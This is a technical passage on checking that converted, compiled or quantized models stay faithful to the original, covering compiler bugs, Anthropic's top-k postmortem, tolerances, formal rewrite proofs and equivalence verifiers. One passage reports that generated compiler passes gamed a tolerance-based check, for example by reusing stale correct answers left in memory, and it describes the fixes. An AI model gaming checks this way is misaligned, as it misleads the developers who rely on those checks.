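Graph optimisers can introduce errors too, although most of their rewrites should be exact in real arithmetic. *OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, the default graph optimiser for the ONNX format, on 130 well-known models. The tool crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 of them, and the optimised model gave different outputs from the original for 34. Outputs differed for 30% of the image classifiers, while text models were mostly unaffected. Some of the classifier differences may be harmless, because the comparison covered the ranking of several top labels, and rounding can swap two labels far down the list. But the paper also traced the problems to 15 distinct bugs, 14 of them previously unknown, affecting nine of the tool's 47 passes.

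Compiler bugs have been hard to find with automatic tests. Li and colleagues reviewed 2,542 reports about torch.compile from two years and identified 116 confirmed bugs that gave wrong outputs. The largest group, with 25 bugs, involved operations that overwrite a tensor while another part of the model still refers to the same memory. The team then tested five fuzzers, programs that generate test models automatically, on the 77 bugs they could reproduce. Together the fuzzers caught 26 of these bugs, but none of the 15 that arose while the compiler was building or reusing a graph. Four of those 15 needed a special test, such as running the compiled model repeatedly, and the other 11 involved ordinary Python logic or changes of context that the fuzzers rarely put into their models.

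Knowledge of past bugs helps testers find new ones. Li and colleagues had language models rewrite PyTorch's existing tests to include patterns that had triggered earlier bugs. The rewritten tests uncovered 23 new bugs, and PyTorch's developers marked 14 of them as high priority.

Serving engines also introduce bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and reports that over 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. *Ekka* (2026) examines only silent errors, using 70 reports from vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom (43.8%) was valid-looking text with lower benchmark scores. Kernel bugs caused 24.5% of the errors.

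### A token-selection bug at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in detail a silent compiler error in a service with millions of users. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs lowered the quality of replies from Claude models. One was in XLA, the compiler Anthropic uses to run Claude on Google's TPU chips, and affected how the software selects the next token.

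Claude normally draws each token at random from the most probable candidates. The software ranks tokens by probability and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Because the model runs across many chips, ranking the tokens requires coordinating data between them. Anthropic used a faster, approximate ranking method called approximate top-k, which is meant to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

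In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but a default XLA setting let the compiler run some operations in FP32, so the most probable token could differ between two operations. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005 are tied in BF16, where both round to about 0.4004, but not in FP32.

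In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that fixed the mix-up, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Whether it failed depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had enabled debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

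Anthropic rolled the change back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after about ten days in use, and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after about two and a half weeks. The Opus 3 rollback came after Anthropic noticed user reports that fitted the bug. Engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled the change back there as a precaution.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial deployment to a small group, but they didn't catch the problem. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token doesn't necessarily make a benchmark answer wrong. The evaluations were also too noisy to show the degradation users were noticing, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong.

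The two other bugs made the pattern harder to recognise. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers with the wrong configuration and affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. Symptoms and rates differed between platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more operations to FP32. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

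The postmortem describes worse answers, not lost refusals, but a bug like this could remove a refusal even when the model gives it a high probability. If "Sorry" has a 99% probability of being the first token and the software drops it from the candidates, the reply has to start with a different token.

### Finding the first divergence

Differential testing runs the original and converted models on the same inputs and compares the results. It doesn't need a list of correct answers, because the original's outputs serve as the reference.

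1. Keep everything except the conversion the same, including the inputs and the batch size, and switch off random operations.
2. Run both models and compare their final outputs. If all differences are within a chosen tolerance, the converted model passes for these inputs.
3. If it fails, save the intermediate tensors from both models, match up the nodes that should compute the same thing, and compare them in order from the input onwards.
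4. At the first node where the difference exceeds the tolerance, run the converted node alone on the original model's tensors. If its output is still wrong, the fault is in that node. If not, smaller differences from earlier nodes have built up.

The made-up results below show why the order matters.

| Node | Largest difference in a full run | Largest difference when the node gets the original's tensors |
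|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| Normalisation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Second convolution | 0.31 | 0.0000003 |
| Final scores | 1.2 | 0.0000002 |

The final scores are furthest off, but only the normalisation node is faulty. The later nodes pass on its error and enlarge it.

Louloudakis and colleagues automated much of this work in *FetaFix*, which ranks layers by how much their activations differ and then attempts repairs. It fixed 462 of the 755 faults it detected. A tool by Louloudakis and Rajan searches for faulty optimiser passes instead of faulty nodes. When an optimised model gives different outputs, the tool applies the passes to the original model one at a time until it finds the one responsible. The optimiser's developers then know where to look, though the tool could miss a bug that appears only when two passes run together.

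Comparing layers has practical limits. With a fused kernel, testers can compare only the inputs and outputs. Asking the compiler to save an intermediate tensor can prevent the fusion and may make the bug disappear, much as Anthropic's bug appeared or disappeared depending on its debugging tools. Testers also need to vary the batch size and call the model repeatedly, or they will miss faults like Anthropic's and the stale graph in torch.compile. If both models receive an image that has already been resized and scaled, the test can't detect wrong preprocessing, so at least some tests have to start from the raw image or the user's text.

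### Choosing a tolerance

Testers commonly accept a converted value c in place of an original value m if

|c − m| ≤ atol + rtol × |m|,

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. There is no agreed choice for either. Jajal and colleagues note that PyTorch's checking tool uses a threshold of 10⁻⁷ and NNSmith uses 10⁻³, which is ten thousand times as large.

A loose test tolerance can hide a serious bug. Layer normalisation multiplies values by 1/√(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a converter misreads an ε of 0.00001 as 0.001. When v is 1, the factor changes from 0.999995 to 0.9995, so a test with an absolute tolerance of 0.001 passes. When v is 0.001, the factor falls from 31.5 to 22.4, which is 29% too low. If every test input gives a variance near 1, the tests won't catch the bug before a user sends an input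 that gives a much smaller variance.

Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 would expose this bug in FP32, even at a variance of 1. The same tolerance would be too tight for BF16, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a single harmless rounding step would fail the test. Jajal and colleagues allowed a difference of only 10⁻⁷, but neighbouring FP32 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so some of their 320 mismatches may be ordinary rounding.

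*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) measures this trade-off by planting bugs in low-precision GPU kernels. For kernels from vLLM, the best fixed tolerances caught 36 of 44 planted bugs when false alarms were limited to 1% of correct runs. Catching 41 required allowing false alarms on 18% of correct runs. These results favour fixed tolerances, because the experimenters picked the best ones in hindsight. The paper's own checker, numoracle, caught 41 of the bugs, although with so few bugs its lead over 36 could be chance (p = 0.13).

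Each false alarm takes time to investigate. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), an account of testing the compiler involved in Anthropic's incident, reports that early automated tests produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Some came from harmless reordering of additions, and others from invalid random inputs, such as negative numbers given to a square-root operator. According to the account, even a 5% false-positive rate is fatal, because engineers who spend hours on a supposed bug and then find a flaw in the test soon ignore later alerts. The team put as much work into generating valid inputs and improving the reference calculation as into the test generators.

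## Can a rewrite of the graph be proved correct?

Tests compare the original and converted models only on the inputs someone chose. For Class 1 changes, which should be exact in real arithmetic, a proof can cover every input. The simplest proofs need only school algebra.

### Folding a normalisation layer into a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight w and adds a bias b. In many image models, a batch-normalisation layer comes next. It uses a mean μ, a variance v, a scale γ and a shift β, which stay fixed after training, and a small constant ε like the one in layer normalisation. Together, the two layers compute

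y = γ × (wx + b − μ) / √(v + ε) + β.

Everything except x is a fixed number, so a tool can work out s = γ / √(v + ε) in advance. This gives

y = s(wx + b − μ) + β = (sw)x + s(b − μ) + β.

A single linear layer with weight sw and bias s(b − μ) + β therefore computes the same function as the original pair. For a full weight matrix, the tool repeats the calculation for each row, using that row's constants.

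As a made-up example, let w = 1.53, b = 0.5, μ = 0.2, v + ε = 4, γ = 1.4 and β = 0.1. Then s = 1.4/2 = 0.7, the new weight is 1.071 and the new bias is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.31. The table shows the calculation for an input of 8 in both versions, first with exact numbers and then with every number rounded to three significant digits.

| Version | Step | Exact | Three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Multiply 8 by the weight | 12.24 | 12.2 |
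| Original | Add 0.5 | 12.74 | 12.7 |
| Original | Subtract 0.2 | 12.54 | 12.5 |
| Original | Multiply by 0.7 | 8.778 | 8.75 |
| Original | Add 0.1 | 8.878 | 8.85 |
| Folded | Multiply 8 by the new weight | 8.568 | 8.56 |
| Folded | Add 0.31 | 8.878 | 8.87 |

The exact results are equal, as the algebra guarantees for every input, but the rounded results differ by 0.02. The folded version happens to be closer to the exact result.

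The derivation also requires that the mean and variance are fixed and that nothing else reads the linear layer's output. The normalisation layers in most language models compute their statistics from each input, so s would depend on x and no fixed weight could absorb it. If an activation monitor reads wx + b, folding removes the tensor it needs, even though the model's final output is unchanged.

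Developers can prove a rewrite correct in two ways. They can prove the rewrite rule once, for every model that meets its preconditions, or they can use translation validation, which compares the tool's input graph with its output graph and leaves the tool unproved. Proving the rule adds no work to later builds, but the proof applies to the rule as written for the prover, and the compiler's implementation of it may contain a mistake. Translation validation can catch that mistake because it examines the compiler's output, but it has to run again for each build.

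### Proving a rule for tensors of every size

The algebraic simplifier in the XLA compiler contains 175 rewrite rules. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that XLA's developers hadn't verified these rules, but relied on unit tests and restricted the rules to cases that were easy to reason about. For example, one rule folds padding into the convolution that follows it. The developers wrote in a code comment that they "cowardly refuse to think about" cases with padding between the entries as well as around the edges, and the rule doesn't apply to them.

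Arora and colleagues built a system, also called TensorRight, that proves such rules with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula can involve integers, real numbers and unknown functions. To prove a rule, TensorRight gives the solver a formula that describes a counterexample, meaning an input that meets the preconditions but produces different results before and after the rewrite. For the folding rule, the formula would state that s(wx + b − μ) + β and (sw)x + s(b − μ) + β are unequal. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the formula, the rule is correct. If it finds some, developers can see where the rule fails. The solver can also run out of time, leaving the rule neither proved nor disproved.

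XLA's rules are meant to work for tensors of any size and any rank. Rank is the number of axes, so a list has rank 1 and a table has rank 2. TensorRight covers every size with one formula by representing a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, where the positions can be arbitrarily large integers. Rank is harder than size because the formula needs a separate index for each axis, so covering every rank directly would take infinitely many formulas.

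An example from Arora and colleagues shows that checking a rule at one rank isn't enough. The left side of their rule keeps the first half of each axis, and the right side keeps every second entry along each axis. Both sides then write a zero wherever the index on every axis is at least 1, counting from 0.

- For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the left side keeps 1, 2 and the right side keeps 1, 3. After the zeros, both are 1, 0.
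- For a 4 × 4 table numbered 1 to 16 row by row, the left side keeps 1, 2, 5, 6 and the right side keeps 1, 3, 9, 11. Only the last entry of each becomes zero, which leaves 1, 2, 5, 0 and 1, 3, 9, 0.

The rule is correct for all lists and wrong for tables, so no number of tests on lists would expose the error.

TensorRight avoids checking infinitely many ranks by proving that any counterexample with enough axes contains one with fewer. It first groups axes that all the operators in the rule treat alike. A counterexample is an output position where the two sides of the rule differ. The values at that position depend on which input entries each side reads and on a few conditions, such as "this position lies past the padding on every axis". Dropping an axis preserves the counterexample as long as it changes neither which entries are read nor whether the conditions hold.

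A false condition is false on at least one axis, and it stays false if that axis is kept. If two reads fetch different entries of a tensor, their positions differ on at least one axis, and keeping that axis keeps them distinct. Each condition and each pair of reads therefore needs at most one axis, and the other axes can be removed. For a rule with m conditions and n distinct reads of one tensor, it is enough to check every rank up to m + n(n − 1)/2, or rank 1 if this is zero. A rule that merges two successive paddings has two conditions and one read, so proofs for ranks 1 and 2 establish it for all ranks.

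Arora and colleagues could express 121 of XLA's 175 rules in TensorRight's language. They proved 115 of these, 108 of them in under a second each. Of the other six, three timed out and three involved sums that TensorRight couldn't simplify. They also proved a version of the padding rule that drops XLA's restriction. If a convolution spaces its inputs two apart, three zeros at the front of the input take up six places, so the general rule must multiply the padding by the spacing. Developers could probably have worked this out by hand, but with a prover they can quickly check whether a formula is right.

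The remaining 60 rules may still be correct. Among those TensorRight can't express, the largest group (29 rules) involves operators such as reshape, whose effect depends on the order in which a tensor's entries are laid out.

### Comparing two graphs with an e-graph

A compiler may apply hundreds of rewrites to one model, and a translation validator usually has no record of which ones or in what order, so it has to find its own sequence of rewrites that turns the original graph into the converted one. Several recent tools do this with an e-graph, a data structure that stores many versions of a computation and groups those known to be equal into classes.

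In a shortened form of the folding example, the original computes s(wx + b) and the converted version computes (sw)x + sb.

1. The e-graph starts with both outputs, in separate classes.
2. The rule s(p + q) = sp + sq adds s(wx) + sb to the original output's class.
3. The rule s(wx) = (sw)x puts these two products into one class.
4. The expressions s(wx) + sb and (sw)x + sb now add equal terms, so the e-graph merges their classes. This step is called congruence. Both outputs are now in the same class, which proves them equal.

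Applying a rule adds a new version and keeps the old one, so an unhelpful step never blocks a later step. But the e-graph can grow exponentially for a large model.

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, apply this method to models that run across many chips. Their tool, Scalify, compares the graph for a single device with the distributed graph. Suppose a model must compute 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. One chip computes 6, another computes 20, and an operation called all-reduce adds the two and gives both chips the total. If the all-reduce is missing, the chips continue with 6 and 20. If it is applied twice, they continue with 52. Either mistake can occur without an error message because it doesn't change any tensor's shape.

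Scalify records how each distributed tensor relates to its single-device counterpart, for example that it is a slice or a partial sum. It then uses rules to determine the relation for each operator's output. If an operator adds a partial sum to a complete tensor, no rule applies and the check fails at that operator.

Scalify also tracks layouts. Reshaping a table with rows 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 into three rows of two gives 1, 2; 3, 4; and 5, 6. Transposing the same table gives 1, 4; 2, 5; and 3, 6, which has the same shape but puts the numbers in different positions. One of Amazon's frameworks had a bug of this kind in its attention code, where a reshape put two axes in the wrong order and the transpose that should have followed was missing.

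On a six-core consumer processor, Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, in 2 minutes 37 seconds. It is fast because it works through the graph layer by layer and reuses its results when layers are identical. Zulkifli and colleagues also recreated 19 known bugs, of which Scalify detected 17, and found five new ones in Amazon's software. When a check fails, Scalify lists the operators it couldn't match even though it had matched their inputs. This resembles the search for the first divergence in differential testing but doesn't require a numerical tolerance.

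TrainVerify, another tool from 2025, checks a distributed training plan against a description of the model's logic. It translates the whole comparison into SMT formulas and uses smaller tensor shapes to keep them manageable. Zulkifli and colleagues, who developed a competing tool, report that TrainVerify takes days for Llama-3.1-405B. Scalify gives up some coverage for speed. It relies on 25 handwritten rule templates and can fail to verify a correct graph if they don't cover the rewrite used. A failed check is therefore worth investigating but doesn't prove that there is a bug.

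### Finding the rules during the check

Handwritten rules work best when the possible rewrites follow a known pattern. They are less suited to comparing two separately written implementations of one model, such as a language model's reference version in Hugging Face's Transformers library and its faster version in vLLM. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces Emerge, a tool that works out the necessary rules as it runs.

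1. Emerge runs both implementations on the same input and records the value of every tensor.
2. It matches the inputs and weights by value. If one implementation stores a matrix transposed, Emerge tries transposing, reshaping, splitting and joining until the values agree.
3. It looks for pairs of intermediate tensors with matching values. A match suggests that the two computations are equivalent, but one input can't prove it.
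4. For each pair, Emerge tries the rules it already has. If none applies, it traces both computations back to a shared set of earlier tensors, replaces those with variables, and so obtains a general rule.
5. It validates the rule, either with an SMT solver or on random inputs.
6. If the rule passes, Emerge merges the two classes in an e-graph, updates everything that depends on them, and repeats the process. The models count as equivalent once their outputs are in the same class.

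Some of the rules hold only under a precondition. In GPT-2, one implementation splits a tensor into pieces of width 512, and the other splits it into three equal parts. The results are the same when the tensor's width is 1,536. At a width of 1,000, the first would return pieces of 512 and 488 in PyTorch, and the second would return pieces of 334, 334 and 332. Emerge includes the required shape in the rule, and the SMT solver proves the rule for that shape.

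Emerge found 86 rule instances across five model families. The SMT solver proved 64 of them, mostly rules about layout, slicing and normalisation. Emerge checked the other 22 only by testing them on random inputs. These include the rules for fused attention kernels, whose inner workings are hidden from the solver. Another of the 22 equates PyTorch's two ways of writing a linear layer, and could have been proved with simple algebra.

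Zhan and colleagues claim full functional equivalence for the five models, which is too strong. Attention runs in every layer, and vLLM computes it in a fused kernel, so each model's result probably depends on at least one unproved rule. They saw no tested rule lead to a wrong result, but acknowledge that one could.

Another weak point is that Emerge, by default, accepts weights as matching if they agree to within 0.01. The adapter that rounding erased in the earlier example had added 0.004 to each weight, so Emerge would treat the weights with and without it as the same. If a conversion isn't supposed to change the weights, a safer check is to undo any transposition and compare the stored bits exactly. Quantization changes the weights on purpose, so it needs a bound on the effect of the change instead of a proof of equality.

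Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge on 13 known bugs from Transformers and vLLM. It detected ten and traced six of those to the exact operator, while a tool that compares the two models' tensors numerically detected seven. Emerge also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. Several involved settings that the software ignored, such as one that controls how GPT-2 scales its attention scores.

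In another case, vLLM had left out a step that the first Qwen models apply when the input is longer than their normal context window. The omission has no effect on shorter inputs, so a refusal test of short prompts would never have revealed it. Emerge can miss bugs for a similar reason, because it records only the operations that run on its own inputs. Two of the three bugs it missed were in branches that those inputs didn't trigger.

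### Rewrites that nobody wrote by hand

Software can also search for new rewrites and have a solver check each one before using it. *Axon* (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for Amazon's Trainium chips. It tries swapping neighbouring operations and keeps a swap only if an SMT solver proves that the result is the same for tensors of any size.

Axon found a way to reorder RMSNorm, a normalisation step that language models such as Llama 3 use before many of their matrix multiplications. RMSNorm divides each row by a measure of the row's typical size. This divisor depends on the input, so a tool can't fold it into the weights, but because each row has a single divisor, the division can happen after the multiplication. For example, with the row (2, 4), a scale of 0.5 and the weights (3, 1), scaling first gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and scaling last gives (2 × 3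 + 4 × 1) × 0.5 = 5. After the swap, the chip can compute the scale and the matrix product at the same time. Axon tried to move a nonlinear function in the same way in another part of the model, but rejected the swap because the solver couldn't prove it correct.

The compiler passes that language models write don't come with this kind of proof. People want these passes because existing compilers handle unusual models badly. Liu and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard compiler slowed down 43% of 9,526 graph fragments from real models. They check a new pass by running it on sample inputs and testing whether the results match within a tolerance, but many of the submissions they collected exploited weaknesses in this check.

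Liu and colleagues inspected submissions for forbidden calls to existing operations, which caught 78% of the violations. A monitor that watched operations as they ran caught another 18%. They also found that a pass could succeed without computing anything, because their test ran the original graph first and left its correct answer in the graphics chip's memory. A faulty pass that reserved some memory and returned whatever was there could therefore appear correct. Running the new pass before the original solved the problem.

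This is a strong argument for checking what a pass produces, whoever or whatever wrote the pass. A translation validator that compares graphs symbolically leaves no answers for a pass to reuse. It also requires a proof that covers all inputs, so a pass that works only on a few sample inputs would fail. But the validator needs a definition of every operator in the new graph. If a language model replaces part of the graph with a new kernel, the validator must either analyse the kernel's code or fall back on testing it.

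### What the proofs leave out

TensorRight's proofs treat fractional values as real numbers. Arora and colleagues note that current solvers can't reason efficiently about floating-point precision. TensorRight proves that two sums are equal by showing that they contain the same terms, regardless of order, but floating-point rounding depends on the order. Some rules that hold for real numbers also fail for special floating-point values. For example, x × 0 is 0 for any real x, but in floating-point arithmetic infinity times zero gives NaN ("not a number"). A compiler that replaces x × 0 with 0 can therefore hide an earlier overflow.

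Even a useful rewrite with a valid proof can go badly wrong in a narrow number format. Suppose a row has 1,000 entries, all equal to 1,000, and every weight is 0.1. RMSNorm turns the entries into ones, and the multiplication then gives 100. If the rewrite puts the multiplication first, it gives 100,000. The largest number that FP16 can store is 65,504, so if the chip stores this intermediate result in FP16, it becomes infinity, and scaling it down afterwards doesn't recover the value. BF16 and FP32 have a large enough range to avoid the problem.

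A real-arithmetic proof is still valuable because it rules out errors such as a swapped axis or a missing sum, which can be of any size. The remaining error comes from the number format, and developers can compare it with the margins of the model's decisions. They also need a separate argument that no intermediate value overflows and that rounding error stays small, and no tool described here supplies one. Scalify compares the formats that the two graphs use and caught a number-format bug, but it doesn't calculate how much error a format causes.

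Existing proof methods only partly cover reshapes. TensorRight cannot express them for tensors of arbitrary rank. Emerge can prove many of them for particular shapes, and Scalify handles those that split an axis or merge neighbouring axes, on the assumption that these are the usual kinds in production software. Researchers have used the proof assistant Coq to prove more general reshape rules for a small language called ATL, but they had to write the proofs by hand.

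The checkers can contain bugs too. Scalify has about 9,000 lines of code, mostly hand-written rules and operator encodings, and one wrong rule could let a faulty graph through. Emerge depends on a PyTorch component to capture the graph, so it can't check anything the component leaves out. Axon's proofs rely on hand-written definitions of each operator and chip instruction, and a mistake in a definition would affect every proof that uses it. Formal operator specifications, which matter for aviation certification, are one way to reduce this risk.

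A correct checker may also not cover the program that runs. Amazon's compiler still has to process Axon's output, and the proofs don't cover that step. In Anthropic's token-selection bug, the approximate top-k operation was in the graph on purpose, but its compiled version was faulty for certain batch sizes. A proof about the graph would have assumed that the operation worked as defined, so it would have passed while the service was dropping the most probable token.

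## Can the effect of changed weights be bounded for every input?

Quantization, pruning and merging deliberately change a model's function, so a developer can't prove that the new model is equivalent to the original. The developer can instead try to prove that the two models' outputs differ by at most a stated amount for every input in a stated region. For example, the region might contain every image whose pixels are all within three grey levels of a given photograph. A proof can cover all these images at once, which matters because there are too many to test individually.

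The two main properties to prove are ε-equivalence, where no score changes by more than ε, and top-choice equivalence, which is decision equivalence for inputs in the region.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent, meaning that their outputs differ by at most ε on every input considered, is coNP-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether the networks always give the same top choice. Anyone can confirm a violation by running both models on the input that causes it, but ruling out violations can take far too long.

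ReLU units make the effect hard to bound. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through. If the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear function and easy to bound, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Practical tools therefore compute a quick bound first and do more computation only where that bound is too loose.

### Tracking the difference between two networks

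If a quantizer rounds the weights of the small network f(x) = ReLU(1.04x) − ReLU(0.47x) to 1.0 and 0.5, the network computes 0.5x instead of 0.57x for x between 0 and 1. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.07 in this range.

Finding each network's output range separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on the difference, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same x. In the original, the first term lies between 0 and 1.04 and the second between 0 and 0.47, so the output lies between −0.47 and 1.04. The same calculation for the converted network gives −0.5 to 1. From these ranges alone, the converted output could be −0.5 while the original is 1.04, or 1 while the original is −0.47. The difference could then be anywhere from −1.54 to 1.47, a range over 20 times too wide.

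The alternative is to pair each unit with its counterpart in the other network and bound the gap between them. In the first pair, the gap (converted minus original) is −0.04x, which lies between −0.04 and 0. In the second pair, it is 0.03x, which lies between 0 and 0.03. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a range of −0.07 to 0, which is exact.

The gap can then pass through further layers. If a unit has the value u in the original and u′ in the converted network, and the next weights are w and w′, the new gap is

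w′u′ − wu = w(u′ − u) + (w′ − w)u′.

The first term carries forward the gap from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the weight that changed in this layer. A ReLU never makes a gap larger. It leaves the gap unchanged if both units are on, removes it if both are off, and shrinks it if only one is on.

Suppose the example's output is then multiplied by a weight of 3.02, which the quantizer rounds to 3. The existing difference between the two networks' outputs, which ranges from −0.07 to 0, is multiplied by 3.02. The change in the weight adds −0.02 times the converted output, which the interval calculation put between −0.5 and 1. Their sum bounds the new difference between about −0.23 and 0.01, while the true range is about −0.22 to 0. Bounding each network separately would give −4.64 to 4.42. The tracked bound is slightly too wide because the range for the converted output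 is loose, so this method still depends on how well a tool can bound one of the networks.

### What ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff can prove

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built the first tool that tracks differences through two neural networks in this way. As a basic check, they tried to prove that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy. ReluDiff proved this in less than a second, while ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, timed out after several hours.

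If ReluDiff's bound is too loose, the tool halves the region along one input and treats each half separately. This helps because a unit that computes ReLU(2.1x) can be on or off when x is between −1 and 1, but splitting the region at 0 leaves the unit always off in the lower half and always on in the upper half. On one set of aircraft-collision problems, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal needed more than 66 million.

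*NeuroDiff* (2020) replaced some of ReluDiff's approximations with tighter ones. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With x = 0.5 + 0.5e, for instance, the example's outputs are 0.285 + 0.285e and 0.25 + 0.25e. Their difference is −0.035 − 0.035e, which again lies between −0.07 and 0. Because both expressions contain the same e, the calculation keeps track of how the two networks' outputs vary together.

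The table shows results on networks that classify handwritten digits from 784-pixel images. Each proof shows that the score for one digit changes by less than 1. In ReluDiff's networks, scores typically range from −10 to 10.

| Tool | Hidden units | Change to the network | Region around each image | Cases proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | 300 | Weights cut from 32 to 16 bits | Every pixel ±3 grey levels | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds in total |
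| ReluDiff | 1,024 | Same | Same | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds in total |
| ReluDiff | 4,096 | Same | Same | 22 of 100 | 39 hours in total, mostly timeouts |
| NeuroDiff | 200 to 3,072 | 5% of units removed | Every pixel ±3 to 6 levels, or 15 to 24 pixels free | 410 of 1,089 | Limit of 2 minutes per case |
| VeryDiff | 200 to 3,072 | Same | Same | 457 of 1,089 | Same limit, typically 4.5 times as fast as NeuroDiff |

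VeryDiff also found counterexamples in 242 of its 1,089 cases, which left 390 undecided.

These proofs cover only one score, usually that of the digit the network picks. Another digit's score could rise by more than 1, so the proofs don't by themselves show that the decision stays the same. For the stricter property that covers every score, VeryDiff proved 352 of 701 cases on a network with 200 hidden units. The best general-purpose verifier proved 175, and VeryDiff without difference tracking proved only 23.

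Tracking made almost no difference on the aircraft networks, where VeryDiff proved 150 cases with it and 149 without. These networks take five inputs instead of 784, so halving the input region works well enough without tracking.

The aircraft results also show that a proof attempt can find violations that a test misses. Teuber and colleagues examined 306 cases in which a tool had pruned 5% to 30% of a network's units, and asked whether any score moved by 0.05 or more. They had already discarded every case that failed at the midpoint of its region, so all 306 would have passed a test there. In 150 cases VeryDiff proved that no score moved that far, and in 153 it found a violation.

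These proofs don't fully cover the programs that run. Teuber and colleagues note that no available equivalence verifier comes with a proper argument that it handles floating-point numbers soundly. ReluDiff rounds its own intervals outwards as a precaution, but that doesn't account for rounding inside the two networks when they run. Teuber and colleagues therefore left the 16-bit networks out of their comparison.

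### Networks with quantized activations

The tools above treat quantization as a change to the weights only. Many chips also round the activations, which adds an error at every unit. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a small example where quantizing only the weights causes an error of at most 0.044 over the region. Quantizing the activations too raises the maximum to 0.067.

The tool QEBVerif works in two stages. First it tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, allowing for an error of up to half a rounding step at each unit. If the resulting bound is too loose, it encodes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program, in which whole-number variables record the state of each unit and linear constraints describe everything else. A solver can then settle the question exactly, if it finishes in time.

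The next table shows how many tasks, out of 150, the first stage proved for digit classifiers. Every pixel could vary by three grey levels, and the allowed error in the predicted digit's score was 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

| Hidden layers | Weights | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 units | 79,500 | 88 | 130 | 136 | 1.3 seconds |
| 2 layers of 100 | 89,600 | 49 | 88 | 108 | 3 seconds |
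| 3 layers of 100 | 99,700 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 5 seconds |
| 2 layers of 512 | 669,700 | 35 | 102 | 128 | 22 seconds |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 1 | 22 | 27 | 5 minutes |

Depth seems to limit what the tool can prove more than size does. The network with two layers of 512 units has almost seven times as many weights as the one with three layers of 100, yet the tool proved more about it at every precision. Fewer bits also make proofs harder, because the rounding steps are larger.

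Difference tracking can give wider bounds than separate intervals. On an aircraft network with six hidden layers and 4-bit numbers, its bound was about 200 times as wide, and it proved none of 25 tasks, while separate intervals proved 15. The rounding errors had built up from layer to layer. Separate intervals benefit because a quantized unit's output can't leave the range that its few bits can represent.

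With a limit of one hour per task on a 96-core machine, the first stage proved 60% of tasks, and adding the solver raised the share settled to 89%. This experiment left out the largest network. A proof can also be too weak to be useful. If it shows only that every score could change by up to 8, a decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if its margin is above 16.

### From bounded scores to unchanged decisions

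Difference tracking helps much less with top-choice equivalence, because the region can include inputs whose top two choices nearly tie, and even a tightly bounded change can reverse their order. In tests by Teuber and colleagues, VeryDiff proved slightly fewer cases of top-choice equivalence with tracking than without it, because the extra calculation used up time.

They propose a weaker property that leaves out near-ties. The converted network must pick the same option only for inputs where the original gives its top option a probability of at least δ. If δ is 0.9, the other options share at most 0.1, so the top option is at least nine times as probable as any other. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the margin is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The margin condition then guarantees that the decision stays the same if every score moves by less than 1.09. In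 general, the margin is at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same relation between scores and margins to carry a robustness proof from a pruned network back to the original.

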